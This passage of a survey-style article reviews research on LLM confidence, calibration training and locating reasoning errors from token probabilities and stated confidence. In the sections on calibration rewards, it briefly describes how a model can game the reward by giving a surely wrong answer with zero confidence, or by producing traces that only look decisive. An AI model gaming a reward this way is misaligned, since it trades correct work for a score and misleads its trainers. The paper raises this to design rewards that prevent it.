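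That count is weaker evidence than it appears. Thoria and colleagues classify a combination as committed if its best early window beats the whole trace, and they use the same test to count it as a success, so all 14 committed combinations were certain to pass. Choosing the best of several windows also makes a small advantage likely by chance, and the pooled advantage in the committed group was only 0.013 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.020). Gemma 4 on MATH-500 also counts four times among the 23 because they split its results by difficulty. Without the split, the count is 17 of 20.

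A drop in AUPR also doesn't prove that the model committed to an answer. The whole trace includes its beginning, so it can't contain less information than the beginning alone. The classifier does worse because its features mix early and late tokens, so a long, uneventful ending weakens the effect of an early warning sign. Grünefeld and colleagues' method avoids some of this loss by keeping the first quarter of the trace separate. Thoria and colleagues cite more direct evidence of early commitment, from research that used a model's internal activations to read its final answer well before the model wrote it.

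Early commitment matters for self-consistency because repeated sampling can confirm an error. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to the running example, 105, in 70% of its attempts and the correct answer, 147, in the rest. A majority vote over 15 attempts picks 105 about 95% of the time, and a vote over 101 attempts picks it almost every time. The share of votes for 105 stays near 0.7, which looks like fair confidence in that answer. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model produces an answer, but not of the chance that the answer is right.

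Thoria and colleagues sampled 15 answers per question on GPQA-Diamond to test whether token-level uncertainty could fill this gap. They used three models they had earlier classified on this benchmark, Gemma 4 as committed and two Qwen3.5 models as persistent. Agreement between samples detected wrong answers far better than the token-level features of a single answer, with AUPRs of about 0.78 and 0.42. Combining the two raised AUPR by 0.026 for Gemma 4 and by 0.035 and 0.045 for the Qwen models. If committed failure were the main weakness of agreement, token-level features should have helped most with Gemma 4, but they helped least there. However, with only 198 questions, the confidence intervals for individual gains include zero, so the differences between models are weak evidence.

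Token-level confidence was more useful for deciding when to skip repeated sampling. Thoria and colleagues ranked the questions by the confidence of a single answer and skipped the vote over repeated samples for the most confident ones. With Gemma 4, the vote was wrong on 20 of 196 questions. None of these were among the most confident 30%, and one was among the most confident 45%. With the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the vote was wrong on 24 questions, none of them among the most confident 20%. These results depended on removing the text after the final answer. With that text included, seven of Gemma 4's 20 errors were among the most confident 20%.

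### Training on final answers

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. *RL-ARC* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

This reward favours certainty even when the model lacks the knowledge to justify it. Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. If it chooses A with probability $a$, its expected reward is

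$$0.6a + 0.4(1-a) = 0.4 + 0.2a$$

which is highest at $a = 1$. A model trained to predict the right answers as text would instead do best at $a = 0.6$, because the usual loss, $-\log p$, heavily penalises a low probability for what actually comes next. Reinforcement learning thus pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked this process in Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, during training with GRPO, a method that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy also improved, but a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

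A model can become more confident in all its answers without changing how its scores rank them. The scores then fall in a narrower range, which is a problem mainly when noise or rounding is large compared with the remaining differences. For example, a model that states its confidence in steps of five percentage points would probably give the same number to a right answer at 0.99 and a wrong one at 0.97.

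Token-level signals also differ between right and wrong traces in models trained to reason at length. *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such traces from the 2024 AIME and found that entropy fell more often and more sharply in the right ones, while it tended to stay high in the wrong ones. The paper pooled traces from different problems, so some of this difference may come from the difficulty of the problems.

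### Rewarding confidence itself

Training a model to correct its overconfidence can make its answers worse if the reward depends only on calibration. Let $p$ be the stated confidence, $q$ the true chance that the answer is right, and $y$ equal 1 if it is right and 0 if not. If the reward is the negative Brier score, $-(p-y)^2$, the model does best by stating $p = q$, for an average reward of $-q(1-q)$. A model with a 40% chance of being right then gets −0.24 on average. It could get 0, the maximum, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns of this incentive and gives conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

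Adding the reward for correctness removes the problem:

$$r = y - (p-y)^2$$

This equals $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, so the average is $2pq - p^2$. The average is still highest at $p = q$, where it equals $q^2$. The model now does best by stating its true chance of being right, and it always gains from raising that chance. *RL-ARC* credits Damani and colleagues with observing that only accurate answers with appropriate confidence can get the best score.

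In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions with this reward. Its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of its errors that were strongly overconfident, which they define as having a stated confidence above 0.7, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

If the model had stated 35.8% confidence for every answer, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.230. Its Brier score actually fell from 0.504 to 0.166, so besides being lower overall, its confidence must have distinguished some right answers from wrong ones. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, a number of wrong answers still had moderate confidence.

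*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, however, found that existing calibration training methods made Qwen3-8B better calibrated but less accurate. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after training with a calibration reward, stated confidence stays concentrated on a few values that right and wrong answers share. Rescaling can't separate answers that have the same score.

The model's habits before reinforcement learning are one likely cause. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model samples, so a model that nearly always states 95% rarely learns that 40% would have received a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore adds an earlier stage in which the model learns to use a wide range of values, with targets based on its own sampled answers. This improved calibration and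 the separation of right from wrong answers across 16 benchmarks.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write an uncertainty marker during its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that had a marker rose from 38% to 59%. This helps a verifier that has only the text, but about four in ten wrong answers still had no marker.

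Training can reward token-level confidence too. Jiang and colleagues give a bonus based on how much entropy falls from one token to the next:

$$\text{ERR} = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{T} \max(H_{t-1} - H_t - \epsilon,\ 0)}{\log(T+1)}$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$, $T$ is the length of the reasoning and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that filters out noise. They give the bonus only when the final answer is right. Without that condition, a model could earn it with traces that look decisive but are wrong. The condition protects the training, but a verifier's threshold may no longer be valid afterwards, because the model has learned to produce the very pattern that the verifier treats as evidence. Anyone using entropy to check such a model should measure its accuracy again after training.

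### More reasoning effort

The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers also affects its confidence. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025 to state their confidence, and the models often gave figures above 85% even when they were wrong. Mei and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort for two of the models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and averaged the results.

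On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. Most of the drop in ECE follows from the higher accuracy. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If that was true at both effort settings, ECE would have fallen by the full 10.8 points had average confidence stayed the same, so average confidence must have risen by about five points.

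On SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions, more reasoning effort raised accuracy slightly and expected calibration error (ECE) much more. The models became more confident in their wrong answers. Accuracy barely changed, so this is unlikely to be because extra reasoning fixed the tentative errors and left the confident ones, which would also raise the average confidence of wrong answers. A model can't derive a fact it doesn't know by thinking longer, but it can produce more text in support of its guess.

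Mei and colleagues suggest that the models' token distributions concentrate on the most likely continuation. This is a conjecture, because the models' logits were unavailable and they used stated confidence instead. They also tested only two models, both now old, and newer training methods may have changed the effect.

Extra computation can reduce overconfidence if the model uses it to criticize its reasoning. Mei and colleagues gave a finished trace to a fresh session and asked it to look for flaws and state a new confidence. In one case, a model had dated a commission by Jasper Johns to 1961 with 75% confidence (the correct year was 1969). The review found that the date rested on guesses from biographical details and lowered the confidence to 20%. Prompts that explicitly asked for flaws lowered the average ECE, most clearly on SimpleQA, whereas a neutral request to reconsider raised it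 slightly. The review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it has to be tested on each model before use.

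## Looking for the first wrong step in the scores

When a whole answer gets a low confidence score, someone still has to check the trace. An obvious shortcut is to look for where the model's confidence dropped. Most methods split the trace into steps, compute a score such as entropy for every token, combine the token scores within each step, and flag the most uncertain steps.

The running example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that in step 2 the model gave "multiplication" a probability of 0.6 and "addition" a probability of 0.4, for an entropy of 0.67 nats, and that the step's other eleven tokens had an entropy of 0.02 each. The step's maximum entropy is 0.67 and its mean is 0.07. Step 1 might open with any of three equally likely words, such as "First", "Start" or "Begin", for an entropy of 1.10. If its other eleven tokens also have an entropy of 0.02 each, step 1 has both the higher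 maximum and the higher mean (0.11). The program then flags step 1, which is correct, because its first word was hard to predict.

### What counts as the location

Testing such a flag requires a decision about which step it should point to. Zhao and colleagues, as described earlier, dropped everything after the first wrong step. Their annotators' 87.3% agreement sounds high, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.42. Researchers usually call that moderate. The formula is

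$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Together the two figures imply that chance alone would give about 78%. Annotators who mark most steps as right will often agree even if they can't tell which steps are wrong.

Other researchers label steps differently. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) counts every step from the first error onwards as wrong when computing AUROCs. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a segment as invalid only if it introduces an error that prevents the model from reaching the right answer. Theron would therefore count step 3 of the running example, 98 + 7 = 105, as wrong, while Zhu and colleagues would count it as valid, and it would not appear in the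 data of Zhao and colleagues.

The size of a step also varies between studies. Theron had the models number their steps, and Zhu and colleagues split traces at blank lines. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits them at the ends of sentences and lines, with exceptions for decimal points and factorial signs. Picking the right line out of five is much easier than picking the right sentence out of forty, so hit rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

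### Entropy where errors begin

Zhu and colleagues found that entropy rises where errors begin. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve problems from two mathematics competitions, AMC and AIME. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment of the traces was valid, and people checked its judgments. A failure onset is the point where an invalid segment follows a valid one. The researchers averaged the entropy within each segment, aligned the traces at their onsets, and averaged across traces. The averaged curve peaked sharply at the onset. Invalid segments also generally had higher entropy than valid ones.

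More than 85% of the onsets fell within the first 30% of the trace. This is partly because wrong traces in the study were much longer than right ones, and most of the extra length came after the onset. Suppose a model makes a mistake at segment 15 of a solution that would otherwise have had 50 segments. If the mistake leads it to write another 50, the error's position falls from 30% of the trace to 15%. The pattern is still useful for checking finished traces, since reading the first 30% of each would have covered more than 85% of the onsets without any token probabilities. That is a demanding baseline for a confidence score.

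The peak is an average over many traces, which the researchers aligned at errors they had already located. A verifier has only one trace and doesn't know where the error is. The peak would help a verifier find it only if the peak appeared in most individual traces and similar peaks were rare elsewhere.

### The most uncertain fifth of the sentences

Wen and colleagues tested whether scores could locate the first wrong sentence within a trace. They collected traces containing an error from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, taking 300 per model on MATH and 300 per model on logic puzzles. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong sentence in each trace, and a person who checked 180 of these labels agreed with 93.9%. The researchers then used each score to rank the sentences in a trace, and counted a success if the first wrong sentence was among the most uncertain 20%. Differences in difficulty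 between questions can't affect the result, because each ranking compares only sentences from the same trace.

A random score would succeed about 20% of the time, and somewhat more often in very short traces, because the researchers always flagged at least one sentence, which is a third of a three-sentence trace. The table gives the success rates in per cent. Surprisal is the negative log-probability of the token the model sampled.

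| Score for a sentence | MATH (Llama / Qwen / Mistral) | Logic (Llama / Qwen / Mistral) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest surprisal of any token | 30 / 38 / 28 | 41 / 50 / 32 |
| Highest entropy of any token | 34 / 41 / 24 | 39 / 50 / 30 |
| Mean entropy | 27 / 35 / 19 | 41 / 39 / 27 |
| CCP | 35 / 50 / 34 | 44 / 54 / 40 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 59 / 52 / 50 | 58 / 57 / 50 |

The highest entropy or surprisal in a sentence finds the error in 24% to 50% of traces. These scores carry some information in most cases but miss at least half of the errors. Flagging only the top 10% lowers the range to 13% to 27%. Taking the maximum generally works better than taking the mean, the reverse of what Ding and colleagues found for whole answers. A single word may make a sentence wrong, and averaging dilutes that word's score. But the maximum also favours long sentences, which may be more likely to contain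 a mistake. Wen and colleagues don't compare their scores with sentence length or position alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain over chance depends on confidence.

One of their puzzles shows why entropy and surprisal miss errors. Three football players swap positions, and the question is where Claire ends up. Llama wrongly wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder, giving "left" a probability of 0.773 and the correct "right" 0.222. Later it began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" and "Now" were nearly as likely, but all three openings led to the same conclusion. The surprisal is 1.38 at the harmless "At" and 0.26 at the mistake, so a verifier looking for improbable tokens would pick "At" rather than "left".

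CCP reduces this problem by ignoring function words and alternatives with the same meaning. It needs the probabilities of the alternatives but not the model's weights, and it beats the highest entropy in all six columns. For Qwen it comes within three points of the best method in the table.

That method, adversarial perturbation, needs the weights. Before a network processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Wen and colleagues change all the embeddings $\mathbf{H}$ slightly in the direction that makes the response as a whole less likely, and then measure how much log-probability each token loses:

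$$\text{Pert}(x_t) = \log P(x_t \mid \mathbf{H}) - \log P(x_t \mid \hat{\mathbf{H}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{H}} = \mathbf{H} - \alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_{\mathbf{H}} F)$$

Here $F$ is the log-probability of the whole response and $\alpha$ is a small constant, 0.0001 in the experiments. A simpler version adds random noise to the embeddings 20 times and measures the variance. In the football puzzle, one random change lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 but lowered the probability of "At" only from 0.252 to 0.248. The earlier swaps affect the choice between "left" and "right" but hardly affect the choice between "At" and "Now".

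The adversarial version added 0.28 seconds to the 12.8 seconds needed to generate a response, and it found the first wrong sentence in 50% to 59% of traces. On graduate-level science questions, it reached 43% for gpt-oss-20b and 50% for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 28% and 39% for the highest entropy. The adversarial version can still miss a confident mistake. In one trace, Qwen concluded that a tractor was the second newest vehicle because it was the second oldest. The first wrong token had a higher score than its neighbours, but the words "ranking" and "Newest" scored even higher.

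### Why a clear average peak makes a poor flag

The sharp peak that Zhu and colleagues found is compatible with these modest success rates. Suppose there are 100 traces of 40 steps, each with one wrong step, and entropy spikes at 60% of the wrong steps and 10% of the others. A curve aligned on the errors would have a clear peak, because spikes are six times as common at wrong steps as at correct ones. But of the 450 spikes, only 60 would be at wrong steps, so someone who checked a step with a spike would find the error about 13% of the time.

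The verifier can do better by also using each spike's position. Suppose 85% of the errors fall in the first 12 of the 40 steps, in line with Zhu and colleagues' data, and the verifier ignores every later spike. It keeps about 51 of the 60 spikes that mark an error and 112 of those that don't, which raises the share of spikes that mark an error to 31%. It also misses nearly half of the errors, because they come later or because entropy didn't spike at them.

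Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with real data in *InfoDensity*. They used five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters to compute the mean entropy of each step in the human-labelled *ProcessBench* solutions, then tested whether the change in entropy from one step to the next distinguished the first wrong steps from the right ones. The change's AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53. The gap between the two groups was at most 0.12 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.53 under the normal model used earlier.

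Over whole traces, however, Wei and colleagues found a clear difference, with entropy falling further in right solutions than in wrong ones. The step-level result conflicts more directly with Zhu and colleagues' finding, since a spike is a sudden change from the previous step. The results may conflict because *ProcessBench* consists of solutions by other models. The five models were computing probabilities for text they hadn't written, so their entropy wouldn't necessarily rise where the entropy of the model that wrote it did.

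The layout of a trace also causes spikes. Grünefeld and colleagues plotted uncertainty for two traces by Qwen 3 about rolling a die. Both questions asked how much more likely one event was than another, and in both traces the model considered a difference and a ratio. It chose the difference in one trace and correctly answered 25%, but chose the ratio in the other and wrongly answered 200%. When it chose the ratio, uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. However, the largest peaks in both traces were at the opening and at the "Final Answer" heading. The first visible error matched just one of many peaks, so a reader who didn't already know the answer would have had to check the others too.

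Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, also found individual peaks hard to interpret from the text. Entropy varied widely in both right and wrong traces, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" could be more common in the right ones. Counting abrupt jumps was more useful for comparing whole traces, even when the meaning of a particular jump was unclear. Choosing the trace with the fewest jumps from a set of five raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 40% to 53% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but only from 67% to 69% for Qwen3-8B.

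Zhu and colleagues' detector, GUARD, compares the entropy of the first token after each blank line with the earlier entropies in the same trace. This avoids a fixed threshold, which might suit one question and not another. But entropy can also be high at the start of a paragraph because several harmless openings, such as "At" and "Now", are plausible, so GUARD will sometimes react to a choice of wording.

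Some flags on correct steps mark places where the model could easily have made a mistake. Wen and colleagues looked at error-free traces on questions where the model's sampled answers often disagreed. They had the model rewrite each flagged sentence ten times from the same preceding text. Among the 20% of sentences with the highest maximum entropy, the riskiest one went wrong in 18% to 30% of the rewrites on average, depending on the model and the type of question. Such flags are useful for studying the model, but they don't help someone find the error in a wrong answer.

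### Confidence stated after every step

A verifier can have the model state its confidence as it works, instead of inferring uncertainty from token probabilities. Theron tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7B). After each step of a mathematics problem, the model wrote one percentage for the chance that the step was right and another for the chance that all the steps so far were right. Theron calls the second number "on-track confidence".

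The four models made 15,200 attempts. The analysis used only problems that a model solved between 15% and 85% of the time, so the model could avoid each error on another attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 found the first error in each trace without seeing the percentages. This gave 2,017 traces with an error, only 66 of them from Phi-4.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
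| Mean on-track confidence at the first wrong step | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Mean on-track confidence in error-free traces | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| First wrong steps with a drop of 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Matching correct steps with such a drop | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| AUROC of on-track confidence within each step position | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
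| AUROC of the step number alone | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.706 |

The stated confidence hardly changes when the model makes a mistake. Llama is the only partial exception. It lowered its confidence by 10 points or more about twice as often at errors as at matching correct steps, but did so at only 9% of its errors. Theron also compared each change in confidence with the change between the same two step numbers in error-free solutions to the same problem. On average, confidence fell 0.36 points further at the error for Qwen, 1.23 for Llama, 0.45 for Mistral and no further for Phi-4. Phi-4's AUROC is 0.500 because it writes 100% almost every time, so almost all its scores are tied.

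Much of the step number's large apparent advantage over the model's own confidence as an error detector comes from the way steps are labelled. If the first error in a six-step trace is at step 4, steps 5 and 6 also count as wrong, so the step number perfectly separates right steps from wrong ones in that trace. Theron removed this effect from the confidence scores by comparing only steps with the same number. The resulting AUROCs, from 0.500 to 0.561, still include steps after the first error. The comparisons at the first error itself are therefore better evidence of whether the scores can locate it, and they give the same negative result.

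Confidence might drop and then recover without justification, which would hide the warning from anyone who looked only at the end of the trace. Theron tested for this and found no sign of it. Confidence recovered about as much after 53 drops at errors as after 64 drops in error-free traces, and most of these drops came from Llama.

The study covered fairly small models not trained to reason at length, and it didn't examine their token probabilities. Entropy might rise at a mistake while the model still states 95% confidence. Theron leaves this question open and suggests comparing entropy with stated confidence on the same steps.

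### Doubt in the wrong place

The models did respond to low confidence when Theron supplied it. Theron cut traces off just after the text of the first wrong step, set both percentages to 95% or 10%, and had the model continue eight times from each version. Theron also ran the same test on error-free traces, cut at similar points, to measure the harm from misplaced doubt. The first two rows of the table give the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer, first with the 95% label and then with the 10% label.

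| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a wrong step | 21.2 → 27.5 | 10.6 → 20.8 | 4.7 → 8.4 | 2.0 → 24.5 |
| After a correct step | 92.6 → 89.1 | 81.8 → 68.8 | 69.7 → 62.1 | 93.8 → 75.7 |
| Break-even precision | 36% | 56% | 67% | 45% |
| Break-even precision with an instruction to re-examine | 28% | 59% | 81% | 21% |

Doubt helped all four models after a wrong step and harmed all four after a correct one. The break-even precision $\pi^*$ is the share of flags that must mark real errors before inserting doubt helps overall:

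$$\pi^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}} + \Delta_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ is the gain after a wrong step and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss after a correct one. For Llama, the loss is 13.0 points and the gain is 10.2, so at least 56% of the flags have to be right.

For the last row, the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine the work whenever the model's on-track confidence fell below 50%. With this instruction and the 10% label, Qwen, Llama and Phi-4 recovered from between 33% and 39% of their errors, and Mistral recovered from 9%. The instruction also made misplaced doubt more harmful for Llama, whose accuracy after a correct step fell from 76.2% to 53.4%.

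The spikes in the invented example have a precision of 13%, which is below all of these thresholds, so inserting doubt at each spike would lower accuracy. Restricting the flags to early steps raised the precision to 31%, which would be enough only for Qwen and Phi-4 with the extra instruction. Phi-4's threshold of 21% is uncertain because it is based on only 18 error-free traces.

False alarms also accumulate in longer solutions. If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and the first error is at step 6, it has a 23% chance of raising a false alarm before it reaches the error. That false alarm may lead the model to abandon a sound line of reasoning, which the break-even formula doesn't account for.

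### Comparing a step with other solutions

A text-only verifier can also look for steps that are missing from other solutions to the same problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, sample 20 traces per question and keep those with the right final answer as references. In one version of their simpler method, NIBS, the confidence of step $t_j$ is its similarity to the closest step in each reference, averaged over the set of references $R$:

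$$c_j = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{S \in R}\ \max_{s \in S}\ \text{sim}(t_j, s)$$

In the running example, right solutions would contain 5 + 9 = 14, 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 \* 21 = 147. Step 1 of the wrong trace matches one of these, but 7 \* 14 = 98 matches none. Similarity can be measured with embeddings or with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another.

The second method, GIBS, represents each trace as a graph that links intermediate results by the operations that produced them. A small neural network learns which parts of these graphs tend to recur in correct solutions. Training requires traces with known answers, but the trained network can score a new trace without an answer key.

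Liu and colleagues tested the methods on GSM8K, MATH and MoreHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They used GPT-4o to label the steps. Over all steps, AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.81 for GIBS and from 0.41 to 0.61 for token entropy. In a separate test on MoreHopQA, they dropped every wrong step after the first in each faulty trace.

| First wrong steps on MoreHopQA (AUROC) | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek 32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
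|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.557 | 0.600 | 0.684 |
| Best NIBS version | 0.538 | 0.711 | 0.663 |
| GIBS | 0.616 | 0.789 | 0.684 |

GIBS is clearly better for the DeepSeek model but only ties with entropy for Phi-4-reasoning. People also identified the wrong step in 50 incorrect traces from each model. The step with the lowest GIBS confidence matched theirs in 40 of the DeepSeek traces and 30 of the Phi-4 traces. These results are more impressive if the traces are long, since a random choice among five steps would be right ten times in 50 on average.

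Liu and colleagues also report that only 15% to 22% of the 20% of steps with the lowest GIBS confidence were correct. Wrong steps were common in this data, which makes such a low share of false alarms easier to achieve. Combined with the paper's accuracy figures for the other 80% of steps, these results imply that 29% to 60% of all steps were wrong. For Llama on GSM8K, the share is about 47%, compared with 6.6% in Zhao and colleagues' labels for the same model and benchmark. If GIBS separated right from wrong steps equally well at the lower rate, about 30% of the steps it flagged would be wrong, and it would catch roughly a third of all wrong steps.

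The simpler method, NIBS, did better on ordinary prose. *PRM800K* is a collection of GPT-4 solutions in which people judged every step, and it has no explicit graph structure. One version of NIBS reached an AUROC of 0.82 on it, compared with 0.66 for GIBS. The 0.82 is the best step-level result among these studies, and it required neither token probabilities nor training. It did require correct solutions for comparison. Someone who can recognise those already knows whether the answer being tested is wrong, so the method is useful only for locating the mistake.

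Without an answer key, the majority answer can replace the right one. On MoreHopQA, this lowered the AUROC of GIBS from 0.647 to 0.573 for Llama and from 0.808 to 0.784 for DeepSeek, but barely lowered it for Phi-4-reasoning. The traces with the majority answer overlapped about 80% with the right ones for Phi-4-reasoning and only about 28% for Llama. If a model answers 105 in 70% of its attempts at the running example, most references will contain 7 \* 14 = 98, so the wrong step will look well supported and a correct addition will look unusual.

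Wen and colleagues tested another way of comparing samples, scoring each sentence by how consistently it recurs across all of them, right or wrong. On MATH and logic problems, the 20% least consistent sentences contained the first error in only 21% to 44% of traces. They attribute this to the method also flagging later sentences, which differ from other solutions once the model has made an error. The same method was the best at detecting false claims in biographies, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.89, while their own perturbation method reached only 0.58 to 0.68. A false intermediate result in a calculation usually affects the next sentence, but a false date in a biography may not.

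### Modelling how errors spread

Since earlier mistakes carry over into later steps, it makes sense to score a step relative to the steps it relies on. PARC, which Liu and colleagues adapted for comparison, links each step to its premises and checks it against only those premises. Its AUROCs on MoreHopQA were 0.59 to 0.64, lower than those of GIBS for all three models.

A simple probability model can also turn step scores into a location. Let $c_i$ be the chance that step $i$ is right, given that all the steps before it are right. The chance that the first error is at step $k$ is then

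$$P(\text{first error at } k) = (1 - c_k)\prod_{i=1}^{k-1} c_i$$

Suppose a verifier gives the three steps of the running example chances of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.90 of being correct. The probability that the first error is at step 1 is 5%, at step 2 28.5% and at step 3 6.7%, which leaves 59.9% for no error at all. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the trace must contain an error, and the probability that the first one is at step 2 rises to 71%. The model combines evidence about the answer with evidence about the steps, and it gives a later step a low probability of being the first error when an earlier one is already doubtful.

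By the same rule, the chance that all the steps so far are right is the product of their $c_i$. Theron checked whether the models' on-track confidence matched this product. Three steps at 95% each should give an on-track confidence of 86%, but the models mostly repeated the number they had just given for the step. At the first error, Qwen's on-track confidence averaged 9.2 points higher than the product of its step confidences.

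Computing the product instead of asking the model for it would remove the gap, but it wouldn't help find the error. If a model gives 95% to each of six steps and the answer is wrong, the formula gives the first step a 19% chance of being the first wrong one and the last step a 15% chance, compared with 17% for each step under a random guess.

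## Why outputs do not identify the computation that failed

Even a verifier that always found the first wrong step would not show what went wrong inside the network. Different internal faults can produce the same output, and a verifier that uses only the output cannot distinguish them.

### Two faults, one answer

Suppose a model evaluates the running example, (7\*((5+9)+7)), in one pass and outputs only the token 105, when the right answer is 147. This case is invented, since the Llama model that Zhao and colleagues studied wrote out its steps, but networks can do such sums internally. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in the Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a line of code containing (4 + 5) \* 3 with 27. Features that responded to "4 + 5" pushed the model towards writing 9. Because a multiplication followed, they also activated features that used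 the 9 as an intermediate result, though it never appeared in the output.

A network asked to compute 7 \* (14 + 7) could arrive at the wrong answer 105 in at least two ways. It might multiply too early and compute 7 \* 14 + 7 = 105. Or it might follow the brackets correctly but misread the first 7 as a 5 and compute 5 \* 21 = 105. A developer would have to repair different things in the two cases. But if the network gives 105 a probability of 0.8 both times, a verifier that applies a fixed formula to only the token and its probability will return the same result for both errors.

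Information theory has a general form of this argument, the data processing inequality. Let $C$ be the fault, $O$ the output and $V$ the verdict. If the fault can affect the verdict only through the output, then

$$I(C;V) \le I(C;O)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A larger verifier or a cleverer formula can lose information about the fault but can't add any.

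The inequality also applies to outputs that differ slightly. Suppose the two faults are equally common, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about which one occurred. A network whose reading of the first number is split between 5 and 6 might give some probability to 6 \* 21 = 126. One that handles the brackets inconsistently might give some to 7 \* 5 + 9 + 7 = 51. Say that 126 ranks above 51 in 60% of misreadings and in 20% of early multiplications, and that the outputs don't differ in any other way. The outputs then provide 0.12 bits about the fault, while the answer 105 alone provides none. With those 0.12 bits, the best possible verifier identifies the fault correctly 70% of the time.

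Such a verifier may still usually be right. If 80% of wrong answers to bracketed expressions come from multiplying too early, it can name that fault every time and be right 80% of the time. But this diagnosis is based entirely on past errors, and would be the same whatever the network had computed this time.

### Asking more questions

A verifier that can ask the model further questions has a better chance of identifying the fault. If the last 7 in the expression becomes an 8, multiplying too early gives 7 \* 14 + 8 = 106, while reading the first 7 as a 5 gives 5 \* 22 = 110. This works only if the fault recurs on the new expression, and only for faults that someone has thought of. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) says that inferring an algorithm from behaviour alone is difficult, though not necessarily impossible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*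 (2025) calls methods based on inputs and outputs fundamentally limited, because several explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well.

Some systems cannot be told apart by their outputs, however many inputs are tested. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a small recurrent network, whose units feed signals back to one another, and a chain in which signals only move forward. If the output is read after a fixed delay, the two networks produce the same outputs with the same probabilities for any input, so input-output trials provide no evidence about which network is which. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

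He and colleagues also derive how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. If the experimenter accepts a chance $\alpha$ of asserting something false, the average number of trials is at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

where $D^*$ is the information per trial that separates the real mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. When $D^*$ is zero, more data don't help. What matters then is which parts of the system the experiment can reach.

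The researchers built that pair of networks to be indistinguishable, but reading the output at another delay could separate them. Evidence from a real language model is less clear-cut. He et al. examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small open model, that differed only in their random seed. On a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, all ten were 91% to 99% accurate. They then searched for the smallest set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, that carried the answer. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set the search found had five.

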